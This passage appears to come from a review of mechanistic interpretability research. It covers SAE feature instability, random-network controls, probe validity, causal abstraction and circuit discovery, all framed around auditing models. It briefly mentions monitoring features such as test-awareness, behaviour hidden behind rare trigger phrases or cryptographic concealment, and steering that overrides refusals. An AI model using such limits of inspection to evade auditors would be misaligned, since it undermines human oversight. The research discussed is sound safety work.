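A researcher has to choose the size of the dictionary, and the list of features changes with that choice. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, asked whether any size gives a canonical list, meaning a unique and complete list of features that can't be divided further.

"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" tested completeness by moving entries from a larger SAE into a smaller one, using eight SAEs for GPT-2 small and two for Gemma 2 2B. If an added entry improves the reconstruction, the smaller SAE lacked some of that entry's information. If it makes the reconstruction worse, the smaller SAE already had that information, which is now counted twice. Of the 1,536 entries in one GPT-2 SAE, 657 had no close counterpart in an SAE half the size, including one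 that responded to the phrase "make sure". Adding entries of this kind usually improved the reconstruction.

The largest dictionary available isn't necessarily the best choice, because larger SAEs also combine features that smaller ones keep apart. SAEs are trained to use few entries at a time, and one entry for "cooking, in French" can replace separate entries for the topic and the language. Leask and colleagues tested this by training one SAE on the directions of 49,152 entries from another. The new SAE had only 2,304 entries and used about four of them to rebuild each direction. The entry for Albert Einstein broke down into parts that included scientists, famous people, Germany and words that start with E.

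A language model that saw only the descriptions of an entry's parts picked the right entry from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. However, the second SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so the listed parts may not fully account for an entry such as "Einstein". The study also left out the largest SAEs. It recommends trying several sizes to see which suits the task, which is reasonable for research but less helpful to an auditor who wants to know whether a list is complete.

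The list of features changes even if its size stays the same. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two TopK SAEs on one MLP of a small model, Pythia 160M. Both had 32,768 entries and saw the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. Only the random seed, which sets the starting weights, differed.

An algorithm then paired each entry in one SAE with an entry in the other to make the pairs as similar as possible overall. Paulo and Belrose counted an entry as shared if its encoder and decoder weights were both matched to the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 (1 means the same direction, 0 means perpendicular). Only 42% of entries were shared. For SAEs with 131,000 entries trained on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. When they trained nine SAEs on the small model, about 35% of the entries in a typical one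 appeared in none of the other eight.

Some of the unshared entries had good labels. One SAE had an entry for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.865 in the detection test. The closest entry in the other SAE was almost unrelated. An auditor who trained only the second SAE would not have seen this feature listed.

Longer training increased the overlap, while larger dictionaries reduced it. Older SAEs, which use an L1 penalty, were more consistent than TopK SAEs, so the design that reconstructs activations more accurately seems to produce a less repeatable dictionary. Earlier studies had found that L1 SAEs trained on GPT-2 shared more than 90% of their entries, though their dictionaries were smaller.

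A more recent study makes this instability look less serious. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, estimated how likely each entry was to reappear in an independently trained SAE. The entries that reappeared accounted for most of the SAE's ability to reconstruct activations and preserve the model's predictions. The unstable ones had little effect individually and mostly responded to rare, superficial patterns in the text.

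The differences between SAEs trained with different seeds also weren't random. On artificial data where the researchers knew the true features, the SAEs found the same low-dimensional space but divided it into different dictionary entries, much as dictionaries of three, four or seven directions can all describe the same circle. Researchers could therefore compare whole spaces between SAEs and ignore how each SAE divides them. This comparison would help less with misbehaviour triggered by one unusual phrase, because the entry for that phrase, like a neuron's rare mode, might have almost no effect on average.

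### Plausible labels for an untrained network

An interpretability method should give different results on a trained model and on one with random weights, which has learned nothing. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) tests this on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

The researchers prepared several versions of each model. One had its weights from before training. In two others, they replaced the trained weights with random numbers of similar size, either everywhere or everywhere except in the embeddings and the final matrix. As a control, they took the trained model and gave each token a new random embedding every time it appeared. They trained SAEs on all the versions and used the fuzzing test to score the labels of 100 entries from each SAE.

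In the larger models, labels from random networks often scored about as well as those from the trained network. Only the control scored near chance. The gap between random and trained networks was wider in the smallest models, which agrees with an earlier Anthropic experiment where the scores separated a trained one-layer transformer from a random one.

Random networks can do this well because text already has a sparse structure. Any one word is absent from most passages, and a random network still turns each word into a fairly consistent vector. An SAE can learn an entry for that vector, and a label such as "the word *tower*" will predict the entry's activity very well. Heap and colleagues confirmed that entries from random networks mostly responded to one or a few tokens at every depth. In the trained models, entries in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as expected if they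 represented something more abstract.

These SAEs were arguably right about the random networks, which do pass on information about individual words, and the result doesn't show that entries from trained models are meaningless. But it does show that a high average score for labels is weak evidence that an SAE has found anything the model learned. The comparison with a random network takes little enough compute that it could be routine.

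### Small changes in wording

If an auditor reads a model's features to decide whether a request is dangerous, the features shouldn't change much when someone rewords the request. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) used published SAEs and transcoders for five open models to measure how much the most active features can change.

They took sentences from Wikipedia and, in each, chose a target word with many meanings. In the mildest version of the test, they replaced one earlier word with a dictionary synonym. They recorded the target word's activation for every replacement and used the lowest and highest value of each coordinate to define the smallest box containing all the activations. They then used an optimisation procedure to search the box for the point where the 20 most active entries differed most from those of the original sentence.

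They measured overlap as the number of entries in both lists divided by the number in either. The table gives the average for the worst layer of each model, along with the results when a language model rephrased the whole sentence.

| Model | SAE, one synonym | SAE, rephrased sentence | Transcoder, one synonym | Transcoder, rephrased sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.27 | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.38 |
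| Gemma 2 2B | 0.62 | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.20 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.47 | 0.20 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.56 | 0.21 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 0.37 | 0.12 | not tested | not tested |

An overlap of 0.27 means that about 8 or 9 of the original 20 entries remain, and 0.62 means about 15. The box contains many combinations of coordinates that none of the reworded sentences produced, and perhaps no sentence could, so these are not the overlaps after an actual change of synonym. In the paper's main example, which asks how someone could culture a sample with laboratory equipment, the permitted change is from "someone" to "somebody". The search found a point in the surrounding box where all four biological entries dropped out of the top eight, but the paper doesn't report that changing the word alone had this effect. The figures are best read as estimates of how far the overlap could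 fall near a harmless rewording. The search may have missed worse points, so the true minimum could be lower.

An SAE whose entries never changed would score perfectly on stability but explain nothing, so Ladner and Althoff also used a verifier, a program that proves limits on what a network can do over a whole range of inputs. For each box, the verifier certified an upper bound on the SAE's reconstruction error in every coordinate. They then retrained an SAE for layer 6 of GPT-2 to keep the range of possible errors small, and the certified bound fell by about 90%. On the original sentences, the average number of active entries fell from 74 to 14, and reconstruction became slightly worse.

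Yet the verifier could prove for only 2 or 3 of the top 20 entries that they would stay in the top 20 throughout the box. The real number may be higher, because the proof assumes that an entry could be at its lowest value while all the others are at their highest, even if no single activation allows this.

The low number may come from GPT-2 rather than the SAE. Ladner and Althoff think the model's fragility accounts for it, which is plausible. GPT-2 changed its own next-token prediction on 21% of the one-synonym rewordings, and a faithful list of features should change when the model's computation does. But the 21% doesn't settle the question, because a model's activations can change a great deal without changing its top prediction, and the points in the box are more extreme than the rewordings. An auditor who approves or blocks requests by reading the top features faces the same practical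 difficulty in either case.

### Whether the entries are useful

Since nobody knows a language model's true features, some researchers have tested SAEs by whether they help with a practical task. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried using them to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including kinds of prompt not seen in training. In their 2025 results, SAEs did worse than ordinary linear probes, which also took little compute. Partly because of this, the team made fundamental SAE research a lower priority.

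Kantamneni and colleagues ran a much broader test the same year on 113 classification tasks, ranging from whether a headline had appeared on a front page to whether one sentence implies another. For each task, they picked the SAE entries that differed most between the two classes, usually 16 or 128 of them, and trained a probe on those alone. They compared this probe with five standard methods that used Gemma 2 9B's raw activations.

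Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether having SAE probes as an option would help a researcher who picks whichever method does best on separate validation data. They selected methods this way because someone who tries enough SAE probes will find a few that win on the test data by luck. With plenty of balanced data, the researcher would choose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks and do slightly worse on average than without SAE probes. The conclusion was the same when data was scarce or unbalanced. In direct comparisons, SAE probes also did worse than logistic regression, a standard linear probe, when some training labels were wrong or when the test examples differed from the training ones.

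An entry labeled "mentions of living rooms" identified English sentences that contained the phrase, with an AUC of 0.99. When the researchers translated the examples into French, the AUC fell to 0.64 because the entry didn't respond to the French phrase at all.

An earlier Anthropic study found a small advantage for SAE probes that combined information from all the tokens in a passage. Kantamneni and colleagues partly reproduced this result. Their all-token SAE probes beat standard methods that used only the last token on 19.6% of tasks, compared with 2.2% for last-token SAE probes. When the standard methods could also use every token, the all-token SAE probes beat them on 8.7% of tasks.

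Across eight SAE designs published between October 2023 and December 2024, newer ones did slightly better on the tasks, but the trend was not statistically significant. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a post by the same researchers, concludes that reconstruction error may be a poor guide to usefulness. If so, some of the effort spent on making reconstructions more accurate was misdirected.

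Classification is a hard test for SAEs in one respect, because a probe needs labelled examples of something the researcher already has in mind, whereas the main attraction of an SAE is that it might reveal something nobody thought to look for. Kantamneni and colleagues also examined this second use. One SAE entry exposed a flaw in a dataset of human and AI writing, in which the AI texts were more likely to end with a full stop. Another responded to ungrammatical sentences that a dataset's creators had labelled as grammatical. Logistic regression could have revealed both problems, but the second entry classified the mislabelled sentences considerably more accurately than logistic regression did.

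Developers in 2026 also use SAEs for discovery. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), an informal collection of early results, describes researchers who start with a transcript in which a model behaves worryingly and look for the features active in it, such as one for distress or for awareness of being tested. They can then use those features to monitor other transcripts. The output is hard to sort through because an SAE produces a separate list of active features for every token. Even a short transcript can yield thousands of activations, many of them for syntax or particular words.

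The same update reports an experiment that trains an SAE on activations averaged over a whole turn of a conversation. In one test, a model wrongly answered that 95 is the highest number below 100 without a 9. The most active features of an ordinary SAE were about digits and arithmetic, while the top feature of the averaged one was about incorrect answers to number puzzles. A language model acting as judge chose the averaged features as the better description of a turn 77% of the time. When the judge had to match features to the right turn out of ten, it succeeded 74% of the time with the averaged features and 95% with the ordinary ones, so averaging loses some detail.

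In their survey, Barez and colleagues find no design that is best for every purpose. JumpReLU SAEs have the strongest record for reconstruction at a given number of active entries, but they aren't reliably better on practical tasks. Transcoders have done at least as well as SAEs in the comparisons so far. Barez and colleagues recommend probes and other supervised methods when a researcher already knows which concept to look for. They also advise treating an SAE's dictionary as one of several workable approximations, and reporting how many of its entries recur when the SAE is retrained with a different seed.

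Some researchers now change the language model to suit the dictionary. Barez and colleagues describe one approach, which trains the model and dictionary together and pushes the dictionary's directions towards being perpendicular, so that each activation has only one description. This removes much of the ambiguity, but the description applies to the modified model, so an auditor could rely on it only if the developer released that version.

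## Why different explanations can fit the same network

An auditor with white-box access can record every activation and test explanations by patching, but several incompatible explanations may pass the same tests.

### Several circuits for one behaviour

A mechanistic explanation has two parts, an algorithm and the place in the network where it runs. Some researchers find a circuit first and work out what its parts do. Others start with a candidate algorithm and search the activations for its variables. In 2025, Maxime Méloux and colleagues tried both approaches on networks that were trained on simple logic functions and were small enough to check every candidate explanation. Neither approach led to a single answer, because different circuits reproduced the same behaviour and one circuit could have several interpretations. Even networks with random weights had explanations that passed the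 tests.

Researchers usually ask that a circuit be faithful, meaning that it gives the network's answers when everything outside it is switched off, and minimal, meaning that it stops working if any part is removed. Many incompatible circuits in Méloux's networks met both criteria. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) shows how this can happen with a small example. A network has one input, which is 0 or 1, and two neurons that each copy it. The output is 1 if either neuron is 1. The table compares the whole network with each possible circuit, with the neurons outside the circuit held at zero.

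| Circuit | Input 0 | Input 1 | Input 0, left neuron forced to 1 | Input 0, right neuron forced to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither neuron | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Left only | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Right only | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Whole network | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

On ordinary inputs, three of the four circuits match the network. Only the circuit with both neurons describes the network correctly, but choosing the smallest circuit that matches would exclude it. The two that remain, one with only the left neuron and one with only the right, are equally simple because swapping the neurons leaves the network unchanged. Forcing one neuron at a time to 1 shows that the circuit with both is correct. An auditor who found only the left neuron and disabled it would see the behaviour continue.

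Some disagreements about what a circuit does are only about wording, and these are less serious than the problem of redundant circuits. Suppose a network reports whether exactly one of two statements is true, using one neuron that is active when at least one is true and another that is active when both are. A researcher can describe this as "at least one and not both", or can treat the second neuron's inactivity as the signal and call it a detector for "not both". These descriptions look like different algorithms, but they predict the same result for every intervention.

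Redundancy also occurs in language models. In a demonstration in Cammarata's essay on neurons, removing 18 neurons from Qwen3-32B changed its answer to a riddle about *The Lion King* from "Scar" to "Simba". In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) asked how many neurons such a group needs. The study used three smaller models and two-step questions, such as one that leads from the Eiffel Tower to France and then to Paris. For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from a simpler question whose answer was the intermediate step, here "France". This made the model prefer the intermediate answer in 28 of 32 cases, while replacing the activations of 12 random neurons never did.

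Twelve neurons have only 4,096 subsets, so Yavuz tested them all. The smallest subset that changed the model's preference had between one and eight neurons, depending on the question and model. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neuron in common were each enough:

| Model | Questions where the 12 neurons changed the preference | Questions with two separate subsets that did |
|---|---|---|
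| Qwen3-1.7B | 10 | 3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10 | 7 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 8 | 7 |

Separate subsets were more common when the model's confidence in its original answer was lower (13 of 15 cases, against 4 of 13), although Yavuz chose the confidence cutoff after seeing some of the results. The search covered only the 12 selected neurons, so the models may contain further alternatives elsewhere.

### Matching a network to an algorithm

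Causal abstraction formally defines what it means for a network to implement an algorithm. Roughly, each variable in the algorithm must correspond to something in the network, and changing the variable must have the same effect as making the corresponding change in the network.

The text "Anna and Ben went to the park. Ben gave a ball to" should continue with "Anna". A simple algorithm for such texts uses one variable to record whether the giver was named first or second, then outputs the other person's name. To test whether a language model works this way, a researcher picks a second text in which the giver was named first, such as "Carla and Dev went to the park. Carla gave a ball to". Copying the variable's value from the second text to the first should change the algorithm's output to "Ben". The researcher makes the matching change in the model and checks whether it also outputs "Ben".

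The difficulty is knowing which part of the activation to copy. Researchers use an alignment map $\phi$, a reversible function that rewrites an activation as a new list of numbers, and assign some of those numbers, $V$, to the variable. They take these numbers from the second text, keep the rest from the first, and reverse the map:

$$h' = \phi^{-1}\big(\phi(h_{\text{second}})_V,\ \phi(h_{\text{first}})_{\text{rest}}\big)$$

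The model then continues its run from $h'$. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps after which the model and algorithm agree. Researchers usually find $\phi$ by training it to maximize this accuracy. If $\phi$ leaves activations unchanged, the variable has to occupy particular neurons. If $\phi$ is a rotation, the variable can lie along any set of directions, and a non-linear $\phi$ also allows curved arrangements.

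Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that this test becomes empty if $\phi$ can be any reversible function. Every algorithm for a task then fits every network that performs the task, provided that:

- the possible inputs can be listed one by one, as texts can
- every layer gives different inputs different activations
- at every layer, some activation would lead to each possible output
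- the network has suitable places for the algorithm's variables, in the right order
- the network gives the correct answers.

The theorem covers changes that copy values from runs on other inputs, which is what researchers do in practice. Its assumptions are fairly mild. Sutter and colleagues also proved that a transformer with random weights almost certainly meets the second assumption if it computes with unlimited precision. The third can fail in theory, but language models seem able to produce every token in their vocabulary.

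The second and third assumptions allow the map itself to compute the algorithm. Because no two inputs share an activation, a complicated enough map can identify the input, compute the algorithm's answer, and select an activation that makes the network give that answer. The network only has to preserve its input and be able to produce the output. Sutter and colleagues accept that this is an extreme form of overfitting, and the theorem doesn't show that anyone could learn such a map from limited data.

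Their experiments suggest that something close to it can be learned. They used the task with two names and Pythia models of 31 to 410 million parameters, and only the two largest models learned to do the task. Non-linear maps aligned the algorithm almost perfectly with randomly initialized models of every size. The largest model began to solve the task after about 3,000 training steps, but the most complex map gave near-perfect accuracy at every stage, including before training. An auditor who relied on that map would conclude that an untrained model was running an algorithm for a task it couldn't do.

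The choice of map also affected where variables seemed to be. In a small network trained to compare pairs of inputs, linear maps worked much worse in the third layer than in earlier ones, as if the information had become harder to reach. With a non-linear map, the difference disappeared. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) makes the related theoretical point that exact agreement between a network and an algorithm under interventions does not necessarily show where the network represents each variable.

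The usual reply is to restrict the map, most often to linear functions. This would have avoided the worst of these results, since linear maps came close to perfect accuracy only in the fully trained model. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) adds that no pretrained large language model was then known to represent such a variable non-linearly. (The circle of weekdays spans two dimensions, but a linear map can find its plane.) But restricting the map assumes in advance how networks represent information, which is something researchers wanted to investigate. If a model did encode something non-linearly, a linear search would miss it.

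Linear maps can also mislead researchers. *Parasite Features* (2026) found that some link causally unrelated features in a way that imitates the variable a researcher expects. In one test, the gender of a sentence's subject came to control whether the verb was singular or plural. Rotations are more restrictive than other linear maps, but they failed to recover meaningful representations on harder tasks.

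Testing a map on new data is a better safeguard than relying on its form alone. Sutter and colleagues' non-linear maps worked on new sentences with familiar names, but their accuracy was low on names that hadn't appeared in training. A test set therefore helps only if it differs from the training data in whatever respect the map has memorised.

### Comparing an explanation with its rivals

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because it made many comparisons without correcting for chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that interpretability researchers should do a similar check by running their whole analysis on a network that cannot contain the mechanism in question and seeing whether it still returns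 an explanation, as sparse autoencoders do on random networks.

The simplest such check uses a null model, for example a copy of the network with random weights. A researcher applies the same method to $B$ null models and counts how many score at least as well as the real network. The chance of a result this good under the null hypothesis is estimated as

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of null models that score at least as well}}{B + 1}$$

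If 3 of 100 null models match the real network, $p$ is 4/101, or about 0.04.

This check changes the interpretation of some familiar results. Linear probes on every layer of BERT, a 2018 language model, could tell positive film reviews from negative ones much better than chance. But none of them did significantly better than probes on 100 randomised copies of BERT. In identifying parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers did significantly better than those on the randomised copies. The other layers may still contain the information, but much of it comes from the words themselves.

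Another test concerned the claim that language models learn a map of the world. A probe on Pythia 160M's embeddings, before any block had processed them, explained about 45% of the variation in the latitude and longitude of places. Random blocks reduced this to about 38% by the last layer. The trained blocks did better than the random ones, clearly so by the final layers. This suggests that the model developed the map further, but much of it was already in the embeddings.

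A null model is useful only if it represents a plausible alternative explanation. Yavuz found 12 neurons in a small model that helped it answer multiple-choice questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. This comparison tests only whether any 12 neurons would do, not whether these 12 hold knowledge about capitals. Replacing their activations with those from other questions about capitals had almost no effect, because the activations were nearly the same every time. The model needed the neurons to be on, but they seemed to carry no information specific to the question.

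Null models do not solve the problem of the two redundant neurons, where every candidate describes a mechanism that is really there. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* therefore asks researchers to specify which questions an explanation $e$ should answer, which explanations they will consider, and how they will measure error. The best explanation is the one with the lowest average error:

$$L(e) = \mathbb{E}_{q}\big[D(\text{the network's answer to } q,\ e\text{'s answer to } q)\big]$$

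Here $q$ is a question, such as what the output would be if a certain neuron were forced to 1, and $D$ measures how far apart the two answers are. The explanation with the lowest error is identifiable if no other explanation has the same error, apart from those with harmless differences such as a rotation. If the only question is what the two-neuron network outputs, three circuits have zero error. Adding questions about each neuron leaves only one circuit with zero error. As long as some explanation is exactly right, asking more questions can reduce the number of perfect fits but not increase it.

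When several explanations fit equally well, researchers should report all of them, along with the remaining error and how much the result varies with the data and random seed. This is feasible even for large models, because twenty null models are enough to reach a $p$ below 0.05, and some kinds, such as a random rotation of the residual stream, need no retraining.

A researcher using this framework could still choose questions that favour a preferred explanation, although readers would be able to see the choice. The framework is also least helpful for large models, where auditors need it most. In the two-neuron network, it is easy to see which interventions will distinguish the candidate explanations. A large model might have a backup mechanism that operates only in certain contexts, and nobody knows in advance which interventions would expose it.

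### The cost of finding a circuit

Even if the right criteria were known, finding a circuit that meets them could take too long. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, studied the difficulty of this search for MLPs. They call a circuit sufficient if its neurons alone reproduce the network's output, either for one given input or for every possible input. The whole network is always sufficient, so the interesting task is to find a small circuit that is too.

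Deciding whether a network has a sufficient circuit below a given size for one input is NP-complete. Anyone can check a proposed circuit quickly by running it, but no known algorithm can find one in every network in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the network's size. Most computer scientists believe no such algorithm exists. If the circuit must work for every input, the problem belongs to a class thought to be harder still, because even checking a proposed circuit means ruling out an exception among all possible inputs.

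| Task | For one input | For every input |
|---|---|---|
| Find a sufficient circuit below a given size | NP-complete | Thought to be harder still |
| Find a small set of neurons whose removal changes the output | NP-complete | At least as hard |
| Find a sufficient circuit with one neuron known to be essential | Efficient | Unknown |

If widely held conjectures are true, no efficient algorithm can always find a circuit whose size is within a fixed number of neurons, or any fixed percentage, of the smallest. The problem remains hard even for shallow networks.

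The last task in the table is much easier because the circuit may contain any number of useless neurons, as long as the researcher identifies one neuron it needs. Suppose a network of 1,000 neurons gives the right output and an empty one does not. If a researcher removes the neurons in a fixed order, the output must go from right to wrong at some step, and the neuron removed at that step is essential to the circuit that remained just before. The researcher can find such a step in about 10 tests by repeatedly halving the range of steps that contains it.

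Adolfi and colleagues think popular methods, which remove one component at a time if the output barely changes, tend to find circuits of this easier kind. That would explain why such circuits often contain unnecessary parts and fail on new inputs. Even removing parts until no more can be removed does not guarantee the smallest circuit. In *An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics*, Niels and Iván examined one widely used set of formal criteria and found circuits that met all of them but contained smaller circuits that also met them. Checking every subset is possible only if someone has already narrowed down the candidates, as with Yavuz's 12 neurons.

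These worst-case results show that no efficient method is likely to work on every network, but training may produce easier networks. Redundancy could also help, since a search is more likely to find a circuit when there are many, although that circuit is then less likely to be the only explanation. Engineers routinely solve large NP-complete problems with programs called SAT solvers, and Adolfi and colleagues show that the one-input version of the circuit problem can be translated into a form those programs accept.

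Adolfi and colleagues doubt that trained networks are easy cases, because existing methods give inconsistent results on them. This is some evidence, but the methods may just be poor. Auditors face a harder obstacle because they usually want to know what a model would do on untried inputs, and the translation for SAT solvers doesn't extend to the version of the problem that covers every input. Cryptographic results also show that, under standard assumptions, someone can hide behaviour in certain networks so well that no efficient inspection will find it.

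### Whether an understandable explanation exists

All of these searches are based on the assumption that there is something for a person to understand. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) call this the principle of explanatory optimism, the conjecture that people can understand the algorithms networks use to generalise to data they weren't trained on. They argue that mechanistic interpretability can't succeed without it.

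Ayonrinde and Jaburi base their case on the fact that a network can generalise only if it has picked up regularities in its training data. Anything with regularities has a shorter description than a full list of its behaviour, and a good explanation is a kind of short description. But short descriptions aren't always understandable, and they point out that compressing a file doesn't make it easier to understand. So generalisation is a reason to expect a compact account of what a network does, but a person may not be able to follow that account.

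The evidence is mixed on whether networks use algorithms a person can follow. The circle of weekdays and the curve that counts characters are both such algorithms, and researchers had no guarantee of finding anything so simple. But researchers tend to publish the cases they understand. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that some networks may rely on memorised answers or collections of faulty rules of thumb, in which case an accurate account might be a very long list.

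They also set a stricter standard than matching outputs. They call an explanation faithful only to the extent that its intermediate steps match the network's activations at each layer. A circuit with only one of the two redundant neurons would fail this standard, since the other neuron's activation would be wrong. They argue that every network has one underlying explanation of this kind, made up of its own representations and computations.

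Even if that is right, people need a simplified version, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that the best simplification depends on its purpose and on how much precision the user wants. An auditor looking for dangerous behaviour needs the rare exceptions that someone steering a model's tone can leave out. Explanatory optimism also covers only what a network does when it generalises. If a model has memorised one phrase that triggers a harmful response, explanatory optimism gives no reason to expect a readable account of the model's general algorithms to include it.

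## From decoding information to showing that the model uses it

An auditor can check whether a model is lying without understanding its whole algorithm, by collecting examples of lies and honest answers and training a probe on the model's activations to tell them apart. Barez and colleagues describe a wave of probing research between 2016 and 2019 that catalogued the information activations contain. But a successful probe doesn't show that the model uses that information.

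### Training a linear probe

Suppose a researcher wants to find out whether a model represents a landmark as being in France.

1. The researcher collects a few thousand sentences about landmarks and labels each one $y = 1$ if the landmark is French and $y = 0$ if it isn't.
2. The researcher runs the model on every sentence and saves the residual-stream vector $h$ at one layer, either for one token or averaged over several.
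3. The researcher sets some sentences aside for testing, preferably about landmarks that don't appear in the rest.
4. On the remaining sentences, an optimiser finds the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ that minimise the average of $-[\,y\log p + (1-y)\log(1-p)\,]$, where

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

5. The researcher measures how often the probe is right on the test sentences, counting $p > 0.5$ as a prediction of "French". For a monitor, the researcher would instead choose a threshold that flags, for example, 1% of harmless texts.

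The language model's weights stay fixed throughout. A simpler probe requires no optimisation, because $w$ is just the average activation for French landmarks minus the average for the others.

### A perfect score on an unused copy

A toy network shows how a probe can mislead. The network has to choose between "Paris" and "Rome". Let $c$ be 1 if the text mentions a French landmark and −1 if it mentions an Italian one. The residual stream carries $c$ past an MLP, and one neuron in the MLP holds a copy, $h_1 = c$. The network answers "Paris" if this score is positive and "Rome" if it is negative:

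$$y = c + 0 \cdot h_1$$

A probe on $h_1$ reads the landmark's country correctly 100% of the time. Setting $h_1$ to zero deletes this copy of the country but changes none of the network's answers, because the next weight is zero. The network does use the landmark's country, but not this copy, so it would be wrong to conclude from the probe that the MLP supplies the country.

In 2020, Ravichander and colleagues found that models also encode linguistic properties that are irrelevant to the task they were trained on.

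### Checking what the probe has learned

A flexible enough probe can also learn the task itself, by recognising each word from the activation and memorising which label goes with it. To test for this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained probes on ELMo, a language model from 2018, to identify each word's part of speech from 45 options. For the control task, they assigned every word in the vocabulary a random tag, so that "tower" might count as an adverb wherever it appeared. ELMo can't have learned these tags, so a probe can get them right only by memorising words. They defined selectivity as a probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

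| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally good at the real task, but the largest could have done much of it by memorising. Measuring selectivity can also change which layer looks most informative. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes it easier to tell which word is present.

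*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks don't resemble language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but the control task gives it the same tag everywhere, so the best possible probe for that task only memorises.

Researchers can tailor the control to the shortcut they suspect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes on activations from a model's written reasoning to predict whether a patch would succeed. Patches from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting an activation's position. One control therefore shuffled the labels among activations from the same position. All 50 probes at the main layers did better than their controls. The average gap in AUC was about 0.28 on a Llama model and 0.26 on a Qwen model.

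None of these controls would show that the copy in the toy network is unused. The probe does read $h_1$, but it is a mistake to assume that the network does too.

### Deleting the information

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested for use by removing a property from a model's activations and measuring what the model could no longer do. They studied BERT's ability to predict words. They trained a linear probe for a property, removed the directions it relied on, trained a new probe on what remained, and repeated this until no probe did noticeably better than always guessing the most common label. For a single direction $w$ of length 1, each removal is

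$$h \leftarrow h - (w \cdot h)\,w$$

Removing any directions from an activation damages it to some extent, so the experiment included a control that removed the same number of random directions. BERT's word-prediction accuracy was about 94% before any removal.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word prediction afterwards | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
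| Detailed part of speech | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Broad part of speech | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of name (person, place and so on) | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Probes identified the starts and ends of phrases far more accurately than guessing, which is right about 59% of the time, yet removing this information didn't hurt BERT's predictions at all. Across the six properties, probe accuracy did not correlate significantly with how much removing the property affected BERT's predictions. The result for grammatical relations is hard to interpret because removing any 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's activations ruins most of what the model can do.

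The phrase boundaries may still matter elsewhere in BERT. Elazar and colleagues suggest that earlier layers could already have used them. The result also depends on the input. When the researchers hid the word that BERT had to predict, as in its training, removing information about the starts and ends of phrases lowered its accuracy by 0.8 and 1.5 percentage points, compared with 0.3 and 0.4 for removing random directions. The method also misses information that a linear probe can't find, and it removes anything that happens to correlate with what the probe does find.

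### Changing the information

Deleting a property can show that it matters, but not what it does. Patching is a more specific test, because the researcher replaces one value with another and predicts the new answer. To patch along a single direction $v$ of length 1, the researcher moves text B's activation until it matches text A's along $v$, and leaves everything else as it was:

$$h_B' = h_B + (v \cdot h_A - v \cdot h_B)\,v$$

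If $v$ represents the landmark's country, a patch from the Eiffel Tower text into the Colosseum text should change "Rome" to "Paris". Steering is a cruder method that adds a fixed multiple of a direction, $h' = h + \alpha v$, usually at every token, to see whether the model's behaviour shifts as expected. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) studies how steering overrides refusals by extending patching from single tokens to whole responses.

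These tests can distinguish features that look alike. In a May 2026 example on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, researchers examined several features that were active on the same prompt and all seemed to be about the colour blue. Suppressing one of them changed the model's answer from "blue" to "red", but suppressing the others didn't change it. One of those others turned out to represent red, green and blue as a group.

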